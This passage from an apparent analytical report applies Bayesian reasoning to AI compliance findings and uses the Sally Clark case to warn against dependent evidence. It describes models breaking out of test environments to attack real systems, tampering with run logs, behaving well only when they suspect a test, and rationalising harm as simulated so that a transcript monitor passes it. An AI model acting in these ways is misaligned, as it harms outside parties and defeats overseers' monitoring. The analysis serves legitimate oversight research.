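| OpenAI monitor that read actions only | 40% | 2.5 |
| AISI monitor that read actions only, Mythos 5.2 | At least 45% | 2.2 at most |

The last row is a limit because some of the failed attempts may also have raised no alarm.

### Measuring again for each model

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". But an adjudicator can't assume that a newer model has a less informative trace. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, can control its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

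Developers may not volunteer the measurements. In September 2026, safety researchers said that GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has since reported a marked decline in how well monitors can use Astra's reasoning. The same article says OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs, though their reasoning showed this openly.

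*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a standard set of disclosures. It treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, with an indicator for each, so that readers can find the first one that fails. Developers could report whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it includes every step needed to reach the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores both on difficult tasks that the model solves. Developers could use these scores to detect some kinds of decline early, but the scores don't measure whether the model is manipulating its trace or whether the trace reflects its actual reasoning. For example, a model could explain every step of its mathematics and still leave out a shortcut it took. For a compliance finding, the most useful disclosure would be s, measured on the accused version of the model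 and on conduct like that in the charge.

### Good behavior in a test

Developers often defend a model by pointing to its clean test results. Here s is the probability that a model which would break the rule in real use still behaves well in the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be being tested, can push s close to 1.

In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In the worst case, a model that would otherwise break the rule behaves well every time it considers this. A clean result would then divide the odds of a breach by only 1.04. This is close to the limit of 1 in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, where a compliant model and one that complies only in tests produce identical results.

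But a model can wonder whether it is in a test and then behave as it would have anyway. Suppose that suspicion arises in a share a of the tests and turns a breach into compliance in a share e of those. If the model breaks the rule in all the other tests, then

s = a × e

If a is 96% and e is 10%, s is just under 10%, and a clean result divides the odds by about 10. A test with the same 96% can therefore be nearly useless or fairly good, depending on e.

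Anthropic's measure for Mythos 5.2 is closer to the quantity in the formula. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If every one of those choices replaced a breach with compliance, a clean result would divide the odds by at most 2.3 for Mythos 5.2 and 3.1 for Opus 5.

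That is a large assumption, because the model might have made a harmless choice, or behaved worse because it thought nothing was at stake. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, awareness changes the model's behavior. The 43% also depends on internal readings, which may miss some cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its safety argument the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

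Researchers could estimate e by running the same scenario in more and less realistic versions and comparing how often the model breaks the rule. If it breaks the rule more often when it is less suspicious, the difference gives an idea of how much its good behavior depends on suspicion. This would be difficult with Mythos 5.2, because if it considers the possibility of a test 96% of the time, it would fail to do so in only about 20 of 500 runs. Records of ordinary use may be more informative, since the autoencoder readings suggested that Claude hardly ever suspects a test in real conversations.

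Bad behavior in a test needs a separate calculation. A model that believes it is in a simulation might do things it would refuse to do in reality, which gives its developer a possible defense. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, nevertheless recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

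Suppose a model that would break the rule in real use breaks it in 20% of tests, because it usually suspects a test and holds back. Suppose also that a model that would comply in real use breaks the rule in 2% of tests, because it thinks nothing in them is real. One bad run then multiplies by 10 the odds that a model would break the rule in real use, while one clean run divides those odds by only 1.2.

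## The Sally Clark case: evidence that is not independent

The Adams defense and the two analysts of the Mythos 5 attack all multiplied likelihood ratios, which is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two babies after hearing a multiplication that relied on the same kind of assumption, which nobody had shown to be true.

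The Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003) sets out the facts. Christopher, the son of Cheshire solicitor Sally Clark, died suddenly in December 1996, aged 11 weeks, and his brother Harry died in January 1998, aged 8 weeks. The same pathologist, Alan Williams, examined both. He first attributed Christopher's death to a lung infection. He later found injuries to Harry that he thought came from shaking, which led him to review Christopher's case and conclude that Christopher had probably been smothered. Nobody had noticed any sign of abuse while the boys were alive, so the case depended on the medical evidence.

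The prosecution also called the pediatrician Roy Meadow, who testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like the Clarks was about 1 in 73 million. A cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), is the sudden death of a baby that remains unexplained after a full investigation.

### Squaring 1 in 8,543

*Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, written for Clark's appeal, traces the figure to a study of about 470,000 births. The study estimated one cot death per 8,543 births in families with none of three risk factors: a smoker in the home, no earned income, and a mother under 27 who already had a child. Meadow squared 8,543 to get about 73 million. Squaring is valid only if a family that has lost one baby to cot death faces the same risk with the next baby as any similar family.

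The Royal Statistical Society (2001) said that the result had "no statistical basis". The assumption of independence needed support from data, and the prosecution had offered none. Unknown genetic or environmental factors might well make some families more prone to cot death, in which case a first death would make a second more likely. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) added that researchers had chosen the three risk factors using the same data they then used to calculate the rate, which can bias the rate.

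Squaring a number also magnifies any error in it. In a rough reconstruction he called speculative, Dawid supposed that the estimate for families like the Clarks rested on only four deaths. The true rate could then easily have been three times higher, which would make the squared figure nine times higher.

In *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, the philosopher Neven Sesardic (2007) defends Meadow. He quotes many specialists who thought that cot deaths did not run in families, and he argues that bereaved parents take extra care with their next child, which could lower the risk. Later data support the statisticians. Glinge, Rossetti and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings of Children Who Died*, examined nearly 2.7 million Danish births and found that siblings of a baby who had died of SIDS had about four times the usual risk. The estimate rests on eight deaths,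 so the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from two to more than eight times the usual. Some of the deaths may also have been undetected killings.

A fourfold risk would change the Clarks' figure from 1 in 73 million to about 1 in 18 million. That probability is still tiny, but it doesn't show that Clark was guilty.

### Two rare explanations

Two murders in one family are also very rare. Dawid illustrated this by applying Meadow's method for cot deaths to murder. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classified as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives about 1 in 2.2 billion for two murders, which would make two cot deaths 29 times more probable. Dawid did not believe this number either, but used it to show that the jury needed to compare the two explanations.

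Later estimates disagree about which explanation is more likely, mostly because they make different assumptions about a second death. *Beyond reasonable doubt* (Joyce, 2002) relied on an early analysis by the mathematician Ray Hill, who put the risk to siblings at 10 to 22 times the average. Sesardic thought it was at most four times the average. He also argued that a baby living with a parent who has already killed another, undetected, is in grave danger, and he adopted a probability of 1 in 10 for a second murder. Hill later put that probability at 0.0078, or about 1 in 128.

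| Calculation | Second cot death, given a first | Second murder, given a first | Odds before the medical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid, squaring both rates | 1 in 8,543 | 1 in 46,392 | 29 to 1 for cot death |
| Joyce | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 2 to 1 for cot death |
| Sesardic, independent cot deaths | 1 in 1,450 | 1 in 10 | 25 to 1 for murder |
| Sesardic, fourfold risk to siblings | 1 in 360 | 1 in 10 | 6 to 1 for murder |
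| The same, with Hill's murder figure | 1 in 360 | 1 in 128 | 2 to 1 for cot death |

The last row combines Sesardic's other assumptions with Hill's figure, which Sesardic rejects. Changing that one number reverses the result, and nobody can measure it directly because it concerns undetected murders. Analysts therefore have to estimate dependence under both hypotheses. Correcting for it only in cot deaths would favor the defense, and correcting for it only in murders would favor the prosecution.

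The likelihood ratio for the medical evidence then multiplies whichever odds are chosen. That evidence had also changed by the second appeal. Tests had found bacteria spread unusually widely through samples taken from Harry's body, and Williams had not told either side's lawyers about the results. The Court of Appeal accepted that he had acted in good faith but found that the results might have led the jury to a different verdict. It also said that if Harry might have died naturally, no one could safely conclude that Christopher had been killed. It quashed both convictions in January 2003.

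The statistics were a secondary ground. The court thought that the figure of 1 in 73 million very probably exaggerated the rarity of two natural deaths and may have had a major effect on the jury. It also pointed out that if the figure were right, Britain's program to protect babies born after a cot death in the family would have been almost entirely wasted effort.

### The rule for dependent evidence

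The correct rule for two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, is

joint ratio = ratio for E₁ × ratio for E₂ given E₁

where the second factor is

P(E₂ | breach and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | no breach and E₁)

If an investigator reruns a probe on a transcript it has already flagged, the second flag is certain whether or not the model broke the rule, so its likelihood ratio given the first flag is 1. Most pairs of methods fall between this extreme and full independence.

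The dependence that matters here is conditional dependence, which means that the results of two methods still tend to vary together when we look only at guilty cases or only at innocent ones. Frequent agreement across all cases doesn't establish this, because good methods agree when both tend to be right.

For example, a detector's scores might follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for innocent cases and 2 for guilty ones. A score of x then has a likelihood ratio of e^(2x − 2). A typical guilty case scores 2, so its ratio is e², or about 7.

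Now add a second detector of the same quality. If the two scores have a correlation of ρ within each group, the joint ratio is

e^((2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4) ÷ (1 + ρ))

When both scores are 2, the combined likelihood ratio is e⁴, or about 55, if the detectors are independent. If their correlation is 0.8, it is e^(4 ÷ 1.8), or about 9. Given the first score, the second then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, or about one deciban. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the first score raises the probability of guilt to 45% and the second raises it to 51%. An analyst who assumed independence would report 86%.

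Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, derive the general result for K scores that are all equally correlated. Adding their log ratios as if they were independent makes the total too large by a factor of

1 + (K − 1) × ρ

| Detectors, each scoring 2 | Joint ratio if independent | Joint ratio if correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
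| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 55 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 485 million | 11 |

The typical ratio never exceeds about 12, however many detectors of this kind an investigator adds. A report that ten methods agree could therefore mislead an adjudicator about as badly as the figure of 1 in 73 million misled the Clark jury.

### Why AI methods make the same mistakes

Methods that look different can share a source of error, such as the labels used to train or test them. The two Apollo probes that failed on sarcasm were trained on the same kind of instructed lies. Each flagged at least 87% of the sarcastic replies, so at least 74% of the replies must have been flagged by both. If each probe has a likelihood ratio of 95 on ordinary chat, multiplying gives 9,025 when both flag a reply, but on sarcasm the joint ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. The same probes' results differed almost completely on the medieval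 peasant, so a correlation measured on one kind of innocent case may be wrong for another.

Bad labels can also make methods look better than they are, because two methods trained to reproduce the same mistake will agree with each other and with the answer key. Labels are also a serious problem in research on repeated infant deaths. Australia's Folbigg Inquiry reviewed the convictions of Kathleen Folbigg, who was pardoned in 2023, over the deaths of her four children. Counsel to the inquiry described a 2005 study that classified 80% to 90% of second deaths in a family as natural. Two other researchers reviewed the deaths the study had called natural and classified 43% as probably natural, 13% as probably unnatural and 43% as undetermined.

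A shared judge is another source of dependence between pieces of evidence. If the language models that classified the Mythos 5 results were too quick to decide that Mythos 5 had acknowledged real-world harm, that error would skew several rows of the analysts' table toward doubt. Replacing the judge with another model built on the same base may not help, because both could misread the same sentence.

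Shared prompts also make evidence less independent. Anthropic reports that one outside partner built all the exercises in which its four incidents occurred, and that every prompt said the model had no internet access. The incidents comprised seven runs, four of which repeated one exercise against one company. The seven attacks are therefore much weaker evidence of how Claude behaves than seven independent attacks would be, since that misleading statement may have contributed to all of them.

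The clearest case of dependence arises when one method uses the output of another. Anthropic tested whether a monitor it uses to review transcripts after the fact, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8, would have caught the Mythos 5 attack. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results. With the reasoning included, the monitor had classified the activity as allowed because of Mythos 5's statements that its surroundings were simulated.

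An innocent-looking trace and a monitor's silence may not be independent evidence that the model complied. Suppose the trace has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and the silence, taken alone, has a ratio of 1/20. An adjudicator who treated them as independent would multiply the ratios and get 1/60. But if the monitor relies entirely on the trace, it would be silent whether or not the model complied, so the ratio for its silence given the trace would be close to 1 and the joint ratio would stay near 1/3.

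A model's reasoning can also help a monitor when the model is candid, though it can mislead the monitor when the model has rationalized its actions. The monitor would have flagged the internal research model's incident, but probably only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. In the OpenAI experiment on models that quit their tests early, the monitor missed far fewer cases when it could read the reasoning.

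The jump to 50% is not strong evidence of guilt by itself, because the exercise was about hacking and Anthropic gives no figure for how often the monitor, without access to the reasoning, would flag a hacking exercise that stayed within bounds. Anthropic's separate cyberattack classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript they checked, including many before the model had reached the internet.

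Williams's second opinion on Christopher has the same weakness as the monitor's verdict, because he reached it after deciding that Harry's death was unnatural. One remedy would be to withhold the other evidence from the examiner, but the Court of Appeal thought pathologists should hear the competing explanations first. A post-mortem changes the body, and an examiner who doesn't know what to look for may destroy evidence. Reading a transcript doesn't alter it, so investigators can run a monitor once with the reasoning and once without it, and report both results.

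### Models with planted objectives

Researchers can measure shared errors only in cases where the truth is known. They can create such cases by training a model to have a hidden objective and then asking others to find it.

Anthropic ran an auditing game of this kind in 2025. Researchers trained a model to seek high ratings from the automated scorers used in training, even by exploiting the scorers' flaws, and to hide that it was doing this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The game showed that an audit could succeed, but it included no models without a hidden objective, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. The teams also combined their methods freely, which makes it hard to tell how often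 two methods would have made the same mistake.

Newer tests include ordinary models for comparison. In 2026, Anthropic tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking. The task was a simplified simulation of a real attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The altered model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from 26% to 52%, and eight ordinary Claude models never did. Carrying out the attack is therefore strong evidence that a model had the planted training. A run without the attack divides the odds of that training by only about 1.6, because 62% of the altered model's runs were also clean.

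The 2026 hidden-goal experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues also included an honest model for comparison. Each study reports how one kind of evidence performs. To measure dependence, researchers would only need to apply a second method to the same transcripts and record both results for each transcript.

Suppose researchers did this with 1,000 transcripts from guilty models and 1,000 from innocent ones, and that a probe and a monitor each flagged 90% of the first group and 5% of the second. These invented counts show what the researchers might find.

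| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Actual ratio | Ratio assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 850 | 30 | 28 | 324 |
| Only one flags | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Neither flags | 50 | 930 | 1/19 | 1/90 |

A flag from either method alone has a likelihood ratio of 18. Once the first method has flagged a transcript, a flag from the second has a ratio of only 1.6, because the two methods share most of their false alarms. Assuming independence would also overstate the strength of a clean result from both methods by a factor of almost five.

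The count of innocent transcripts that both methods flagged, 30 in this case, matters most and is the hardest to estimate. If the methods were independent, researchers would expect only two or three in 1,000. Finding none would still be compatible with a rate of about 3 in 1,000, so researchers would need a larger sample to claim a joint ratio much above 280. A thousand transcripts from one altered model may also share that model's peculiarities. Researchers would need many models, trained in different ways, and would still have to consider whether a planted objective produces the same evidence as one that arises by accident.

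### Ways to combine dependent evidence

A table of joint errors like the one above requires no theory of why methods fail together, so it is the best choice for two or three methods with simple results. It quickly becomes impractical with more methods. Eight yes-or-no methods have 256 possible combinations of results, most of which would hardly ever occur in the test data.

Fitting a model to combine the scores takes less data. Logistic regression, the technique used to calibrate probes, can learn a weight for each score. In the bell-curve example, it would learn weights of about 1.1 for the two correlated detectors, compared with 2 for a detector used alone. But the weights may be wrong for a new model or setting. Vazhentsev and colleagues combined evidence about whether AI agents had completed their tasks, such as test results and the agents' own uncertainty. When they switched to different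 models, software or datasets within the same field, logistic regression became much worse at ranking successes above failures. Adding log ratios mostly kept its accuracy, even though the evidence was not independent.

That is encouraging for a company deciding which transcripts to review first, but it doesn't justify adding log ratios in a compliance finding. An adjudicator applying a standard of proof needs to know how strong the evidence is, and a method can rank transcripts correctly while badly misstating that strength. For example, dividing every log ratio by 1.8 would reduce a likelihood ratio of 55 to about 9 without changing the ranking.

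A Bayesian network represents the dependence explicitly, as a diagram in which arrows run from each cause to its effects. Every item has a table of probabilities that depend on the items pointing to it. For the Clark case, an arrow would run from an unknown family vulnerability to each death. For Mythos 5, arrows would run from the model's actions and its reasoning to the monitor's verdict, and the monitor's table would need separate rates for transcripts with and without a claim that the target was simulated. To draw the network, investigators have to say which evidence influenced which, and a developer can then challenge a particular arrow. Investigators still need a source for the probabilities. Vazhentsev and colleagues cite earlier work that applied Bayesian networks to AI agents and had trouble with calibration and with agents that revise their work repeatedly.

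The crudest remedy is to group the evidence by shared source and count only the strongest item in each group. For two detectors correlated at 0.8, this gives a likelihood ratio of 7, close to the correct value of 9. If the detectors were independent, it would still give 7, although the correct value would be 55. As with specialized probes, the investigator should choose the method in advance, based on its track record, and count its result whether it supports or weakens the finding.

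Nobody has measured the joint errors of the methods used on Mythos 5, so grouping is probably the best an adjudicator can do for now. The suspicious analyst reached a combined ratio of 97. The out-of-context judgments, the answers to questions and the private notes are all the same model commenting on its situation, and counting only the answers to questions leaves a ratio of 3. The two internal readings come from the same activations, and counting only the autoencoder leaves 4. The two results from edited transcripts tested different things and point in opposite directions, so both should stay, at 3 and 0.8. The combined ratio falls to 3 × 4 × 3 × 0.8, or about 29. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, the probability that the model had doubts drops from 92% to 76%.

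Even 29 may be too high, because all the groups concern one model and language models judged much of the evidence. The formula from Vazhentsev and colleagues is for scores of equal strength, so it gives only a rough estimate here. By that estimate, a correlation of just 0.3 among all eight items would reduce the original 97 to about 4.

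## The search of 481 million transcripts: base rates and the choice of a prior

The calculations about Mythos 5 started from even odds or from odds of 1 to 9, and both were guesses. Another option is to start from the base rate, which is how often the prohibited behavior occurs in a stated class of comparable cases. Anthropic's search for further incidents produced counts, but the base rate they imply depends greatly on which cases are treated as comparable.

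### What Anthropic searched

The search began on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company found that it had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

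Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of subagents (helpers that a model assigns to parts of a task), and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and no others of similar or worse severity.

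### What a flag was worth

The first stage flagged 1.9% of the transcripts. Since nearly all of them were innocent, its false-alarm rate was also about 1.9%. Even if it caught every incident, the likelihood ratio for a flag was at most

1 ÷ 0.0191 ≈ 52

Only seven of the 481 million transcripts were known incidents, or about one in 69 million. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of 52 gives about 1 to 1.3 million. This matches the counts, since the first stage kept 9.2 million transcripts, including all seven known incidents. The first stage was still useful because it removed 98% of the reading. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the same ratio would raise the probability of a breach to 85%.

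The second stage was much harder. For a flagged transcript to be more likely than not an incident, Claude's review needed a likelihood ratio above 1.3 million, and reaching 95% would have taken about 25 million. If Claude had wrongly escalated one innocent transcript in 1,000, staff would have had to read about 9,200 false leads along with the seven real cases. Investigators can use screening to decide where to look, but a finding needs evidence from outside the screen. A hacked company's own log that matches the model's commands could supply a ratio in the millions, because such a log would hardly ever exist without a break-in.

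A large search also turns up coincidences. Suppose a pattern in a model's activations appears in every real incident and in only one innocent transcript in a million. Among 481 million transcripts, it would appear in about 481 innocent ones and the seven real incidents, so a transcript with the pattern would have a 1.4% chance of being an incident. An investigator could truthfully tell an adjudicator that the pattern in one of these transcripts was "one in a million", but the adjudicator would also need to know how many transcripts the investigator had searched.

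### Incidents the search may have missed

The true number of incidents may be higher than seven, and the effect on the estimates depends on which stage of the search missed the others. Suppose the search missed 70 more incidents. If the first stage flagged them and Claude wrongly dismissed them, about one flagged transcript in 120,000 would be an incident, instead of one in 1.3 million. If the first stage never flagged them, its hit rate would be 7 in 77, or 9%, and the likelihood ratio for a flag would fall below 5. A flagged transcript would still have a one in 1.3 million chance of being an incident, but about one unflagged transcript in 6.7 million would contain an undetected incident.

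The wider search found all four known incidents, which is mildly reassuring. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in the next catch are marked. If most are, few fish remain uncounted. But the method assumes that the two catches are independent, and Anthropic relied on AI for both searches, so both could have missed the same kind of incident. One Claude monitor had already concluded that the package attack was allowed because Mythos 5 talked of a simulation. Four incidents are also too few for a demanding test, since a search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

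Anthropic could measure the search's hit rate by planting known incidents among the transcripts. It already has about 123 suitable transcripts, from the simulated runs in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions. Staff could disguise these as ordinary logs and count how many the search found.

The count also depends on the definition of an incident. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model called reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior acceptable because its surroundings were simulated. They were in fact simulated, so this was not a break-in. But if a rule prohibited that kind of reasoning, the base rate of violations would be about 17,000 times the rate of incidents in the 481 million transcripts.

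### Which cases are comparable?

Suppose a company reports a break-in during a hacking evaluation of Mythos 5. The logs are incomplete, and an adjudicator must decide whether the model was responsible. The evidence has a combined likelihood ratio of 1,000. Published counts give at least four possible base rates. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference-class problem, which arises because any case belongs to many classes and the behavior may be common in one and rare in another.

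| Published count | Rate | Question it answers | Probability of a breach with a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 runs in 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million | How often does a transcript in Anthropic's wide search contain a severe break-in? | 0.0015% |
| 6 runs in 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | How often does a hacking evaluation with possible internet access lead to one? | 4% |
| 9 runs in 43 | 21% | How often did Mythos 5 act against outsiders in one UK government test? | 99.6% |
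| 82% of 150 runs | 82% | How often does Mythos 5 do something severely harmful when an auditor tries to provoke it? | 99.98% |

The rate of one in 69 million is useful for planning a search, but it would be a poor prior here because the model had little or no opportunity to attack anyone in most of those transcripts. The transcripts also cover unequal amounts of work. Each incident run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, while a subagent's log may cover a small part of one task. The wider count includes one more incident run than the July count, but its rate is about 2,900 times lower. A developer that could choose the reference class after an incident could therefore make almost any breach look improbable by adding harmless transcripts.

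The July count includes only runs in which a model had the opportunity to attack. But it mixes several Claude models, and Mythos 5 may be more likely than the others to attack. The fourth incident came from the set of transcripts that the July review missed, so raising the count to seven would also require adding the size of that set to the denominator of 141,006.

AISI's *Incident Report* provides a reference class limited to the relevant model, Mythos 5. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and its count includes failed attempts and lesser acts as well as break-ins. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that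 it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behavior is in other settings.

A narrower class also has fewer cases. If the 43 runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. They were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the uncertainty is greater. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no such actions in 44 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. A report of zero incidents is hard to use without the number of runs. For example, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That result would support a much lower base rate if the scan covered 100,000 runs than if it covered 100.

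The 82% comes from Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, where an automated auditor tries to draw out bad behavior. Anthropic warns that the rate is probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, and it doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use. The test is more useful for comparing models. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 33% of its runs and Sonnet 5 in 12%, so Mythos 5 should probably have a higher prior than either, but the test doesn't show what any of the priors should be.

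The best reference class for this case would be Mythos 5's own runs in hacking exercises with live internet access, which Anthropic should be able to count. Until it does, the most relevant published rates are one in 23,500 and about one in five. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 would meet a 0.95 standard at the higher rate but not at the lower, which would require a ratio of about 450,000.

### A rate for knowledge

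All four rates describe what models did. Nobody disputes what Mythos 5 did in the package attack. The open question is whether it thought its target might be real, so the relevant base rate is the share of attacks in which a model thought this.

Only seven runs are known, and the disputed one has to be left out because including it would assume an answer. In four of the other six, all by Opus 4.7, the model continued after writing that its target was real. Counting runs therefore gives a prior of 4 in 6, or 67%. But those four runs repeated one exercise, and counting incidents gives 1 in 3, or 33%. After dependent evidence was grouped, the suspicious analyst had a combined ratio of 29. With that ratio, the first prior leads to a probability of 98% and the second to 94%, so whether the case met a 0.95 standard would depend on whether runs or incidents were counted. Six runs from three models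 are too few to justify either prior.

### Ways to set a prior

Both sides can check a measured base rate. It also accounts for the size of a search, which is essential when a case comes from screening millions of transcripts. However, a new model may have no relevant history, and a developer may object that its system is being judged by what other systems did. This objection has some force if the finding depends mainly on the base rate, as in the example of the rodeo where most spectators hadn't paid, but much less if the finding depends mainly on evidence about the accused run.

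Equal odds are simpler because the posterior odds then equal the likelihood ratio, and neither side appears to start with an advantage. But the prior depends on how someone divides the possibilities. If the two possibilities are that a model knew its target was real and that it was confused, equal odds give knowledge a prior of 50%. Adding role-play as a third possibility reduces it to 33%. If the evidence favors knowledge over each alternative by 20 to 1, the probability of knowledge is 95.2% with two possibilities and 90.9% with three. Equal odds also ignore how a case was found. In the example of the one-in-a-million pattern, they would make a breach look almost certain, although the true probability was 1.4%.

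A presumption of compliance puts the burden on the accuser and protects developers from findings based on suspicion, but it is hard to turn into a number. If an adjudicator knew that one of 40 agents had attacked a server, it could follow the Adams calculation and treat them all as equally suspect. Each agent would start with a probability of 1 in 40, and a likelihood ratio of 1,000 against one of them would raise its probability to 96%. But this method can't supply a starting probability when everyone agrees which model acted and the dispute is about what it knew, because there is no group of suspects to count.

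Choosing a very low prior out of caution can also duplicate the protection that the standard of proof provides. With even prior odds, meeting a 0.95 standard requires a likelihood ratio of 19. If the adjudicator instead sets the prior at 1% because wrong findings are harmful, the required ratio rises to 1,881. The adjudicator should account for that harm in the threshold and base the prior only on how likely a breach is.

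Developers and regulators could instead agree on a prior before any dispute, when neither side knows which of them it will favor. This would make it harder to choose a class to suit the case. But an agreed number can quickly go out of date. A prior based on Mythos 5's results in the simulated exercise would be much too high for Mythos 5.1, whose rate was less than half as high. An agreement would last longer if it fixed the class (for example, all runs by the same model version with the same safeguards and internet access) and the counting method, and required a new count for each version. It would still need a fallback for a model with too few runs.

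The remaining option is for the expert to give only a likelihood ratio, as forensic statisticians recommend, and leave the prior to the adjudicator. This keeps technical witnesses from deciding matters outside their expertise, but the adjudicator still needs a prior. A panel that never discusses its priors may have one member who started at 1% and another who started at 50%, and a developer that wants to appeal won't know which prior produced the finding. If the same regulator both investigates and decides a case, it has to choose the prior itself.

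### Counting the trigger twice

Most cases reach an adjudicator because something drew attention to them, such as a monitor's alert. Suppose 1% of comparable runs involve a breach and an alert has a likelihood ratio of 50. The alert raises the probability of a breach to 34%. An analyst might reason that a third of the cases that reach the regulator are breaches, take 34% as the prior, and apply the likelihood ratio again for the same alert. The probability would then be 96%, which meets a 0.95 standard, even though the analyst's only evidence is one alert.

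It is easy to count the alert twice because both numbers look like reasonable priors. The 1% is the rate among all runs, so it still has to be updated for the alert, while the 34% is the rate among runs with alerts and already accounts for it. In Anthropic's search, the equivalent figures are 7 in 481 million and 7 in 9.2 million, and only the first should be multiplied by 52.

The problem is harder to spot when people select the cases. A regulator may open a file because a developer's report describes suspicious reasoning, then calculate a prior from past files it opened for the same reason. That prior already reflects the suspicious reasoning, so the reasoning should count as further evidence only to the extent that it is more incriminating than the reasoning in a typical file. The investigator should write down what led to the case before calculating anything, and state whether the prior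 already includes it.

### Finding the break-even prior

Often an adjudicator doesn't need to settle on one prior. It can calculate the lowest prior at which the evidence would meet the standard of proof, and then ask whether any reasonable estimate falls below it. This is the break-even prior:

break-even prior odds = odds required by the standard ÷ likelihood ratio

With a 0.95 standard (odds of 19 to 1) and a combined ratio of 1,000, the break-even prior odds are 19 ÷ 1,000, or 0.019, a probability of about 1.9%. A finding would hold for any prior above that. In the case of the incomplete logs, the UK rate of 21% is well above this threshold and the July rate of one in 23,500 is far below it. The parties would need to argue about which reference class fits the case, but not about whether the UK rate was really 11% or 35%, because both are above the threshold.

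The table shows the same calculation for the suspicious analyst's combined ratios, 97 before grouping the dependent evidence and 29 after it.

| Likelihood ratio | Prior 0.1% | Prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Break-even prior at a 0.95 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 3% | 23% | 76% | 97% | 40% |
| 97 | 9% | 49% | 92% | 99% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% | 1.9% |

A published finding should include a row like these, so that readers who prefer another prior can see what it would imply. It should also name the class behind the adjudicator's own prior, give both counts, define an incident, and estimate how many incidents the search might have missed. Without the definition, a reader can't tell whether nine runs in 43 means nine break-ins or nine runs with any kind of unsanctioned conduct.

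The adjudicator should record in the finding who chose the reference class and when. A developer accused of a break-in would prefer the 481 million transcripts as the denominator, and its accuser would prefer the 150 runs designed to provoke harm. Either choice deserves less trust if the party made it after seeing the evidence. If the adjudicator rejected a class that the parties had agreed on earlier, it should explain why and give the result under both classes.

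## R v T: uncertainty about the likelihood ratio itself

A break-even prior is only as reliable as the likelihood ratio used to calculate it. In R v T (2010), the English Court of Appeal overturned a murder conviction because an expert had based a likelihood ratio on data the judges thought inadequate and had not told the jury about the calculation. The case started a debate among forensic scientists about how to report a ratio whose value is uncertain.

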